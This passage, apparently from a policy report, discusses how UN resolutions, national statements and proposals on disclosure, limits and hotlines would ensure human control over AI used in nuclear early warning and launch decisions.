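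Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on that paragraph. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the Swiss delegate said the wording seemed to confuse general digital risks with weaknesses specific to AI, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. Both points have some merit. An intruder can falsify missile tracks on a network that uses no machine learning, and a false alarm has to get past several people before anyone launches. But a president needs protection from false tracks whether or not the intruder exploited a weakness of AI, so separating the two kinds of risk too strictly could leave a gap in that protection.

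Switzerland also complained that the text did not address what is distinctive about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons. This criticism seems more important, because the resolution does not specify what a human overseer must be able to see or do.

France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution gave too little weight to the potential benefits of AI. Japan abstained for a similar reason. Egypt supported the text but regretted that its sponsor, Mexico, had scaled back much of its ambition to seek agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had still refused to support it.

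The United States raised a broader objection to another resolution, on military AI in general. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that it said the resolution risked leading towards a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, and the United Nations lists Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the opponents. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes the informal exchange of views that the resolution led to in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, the first UN gathering of its kind.

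The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which include the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, did not agree on a common promise at their 2026 review conference, which ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026).

At a conference to review the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, its 75 member states, none of which has nuclear weapons, warned that AI in command and early-warning systems would increase the danger. They called on nuclear-armed states to keep both kinds of system under human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to Sakshi's *ఏఐ చేతికి అణు బాంబులు.. 75 దేశాల ఆందోళన!*, a Telugu-language report from December 2026.

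The table applies the main texts to the president who orders a launch because of a falsified assessment.

| Text | What people must control | Would the launch break it? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, British and US statement, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Yes, if no person checked the assessment; arguable if someone merely forwarded it | All three repeated it in October 2025 |
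| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The same, for decisions to start or end nuclear use | The same | Cotton repeated the promise in March 2025; a new review could replace it |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | No known withdrawal |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision, with safeguards on weapons and orders | Probably not | Presumably in force |
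| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | NC3 systems, including those with AI | Possibly, depending on what counts as oversight | Not binding; no nuclear-armed state voted for it |
| India's statement, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Current |

### Telling leaders where AI was used

Shanahan's proposal to disclose the use of generative AI in nuclear assessments wouldn't cover the example, because the program that produced the false score classifies and combines sensor data and isn't normally considered generative AI. The rule would have to cover every learned model that materially affected the assessment. Shanahan's broader principle would do this, because it requires leaders to understand what role, if any, AI played in the intelligence and recommendations they receive.

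A label saying that AI helped prepare a report could soon become useless, because busy officials will stop noticing it if nearly every report carries it. It would be more useful to tell the president which sensors detected the missiles, whether their data passed through the same program, and whether anyone had checked the readings separately.

Even a good label takes time to read and discuss, and Shanahan concedes that leaders in a crisis may not have time to ask how AI affected the reports they receive. So Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to study the connections now, including those from conventional systems, and to share the results with senior officials. A president who already knew that two alerts depended on one program could immediately give their agreement less weight.

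Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold information within a government, because the recipients already have access to classified warning data. It is a stronger reason to withhold it from other countries, since a list of models and suppliers would help an opponent find weaknesses. The General Assembly allowed for this by asking nuclear-armed states to share their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". A government can use that exception to withhold almost anything, but it could publish its rule for checking an automated warning without revealing any sensor or threshold.

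### Limits on AI in warning

Dumbacher's proposal to keep AI out of early warning altogether would remove the learned program from the example, but the intruder could still put false tracks on the screen, as happened by accident in 1979. A ban would also give up any reduction in ordinary false alarms that machine learning could provide. France, Britain and the United States would presumably object to a ban even more strongly than they did to the UN resolution, which did not ban anything.

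An international ban would be extremely hard to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but nobody outside a command centre can see whether its computers run fixed rules or a trained network. Inspectors would need access to some of a country's most secret software, and what they learned could help their own government deceive it. The inspected country could also install a different program as soon as the inspectors left.

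Verification matters less for limits that a government adopts for its own protection. A country that starts a nuclear war because of a false alarm would probably be destroyed too, so it has a strong reason to check its warnings whether or not its rival does the same. But an insecure government might abandon such limits in a crisis, when they are most needed, because it fears missing a surprise attack.

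A narrower limit would preserve more of the benefit. A government could let learned software flag possible attacks, but require officers to confirm any attack assessment using readings that had not passed through that software. This would turn the phrase "critical to informing" into a procedure that people could practise and audit. Confirmation would take time, and the government would have to keep separate data links and trained crews that a more automated system might replace.

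### Talking to the other side

Officers who still can't tell whether a warning is real might ask the country that has supposedly attacked, but a government that had launched a surprise attack would also deny it. A denial is useful when it comes with something the officers can check, such as the planned path of a research rocket. Sharing live sensor data would be more convincing, but it would reveal what the sensors can and can't detect. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but it never opened.

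Contacting the other government is most likely to help when a third party has caused the alarm, because both governments then want to expose the deception. They would need a channel that the deceiver could neither block nor imitate. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has always carried written messages instead of speech, so a cloned voice would not work on it, but a forged message might. Composing, translating and answering a message could also take longer than the president has.

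In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles. Such notice would help officers recognise a harmless launch that might otherwise look like an attack. It can't help them tell a false track from a real attack, because neither would be announced in advance.

Shanahan recommends official and unofficial talks between rival states on AI and nuclear weapons. Such talks could settle who sends a launch notice, how the other side checks that it is genuine, and how quickly it reaches the people on duty. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in 1995, but the message did not reach the radar crews.
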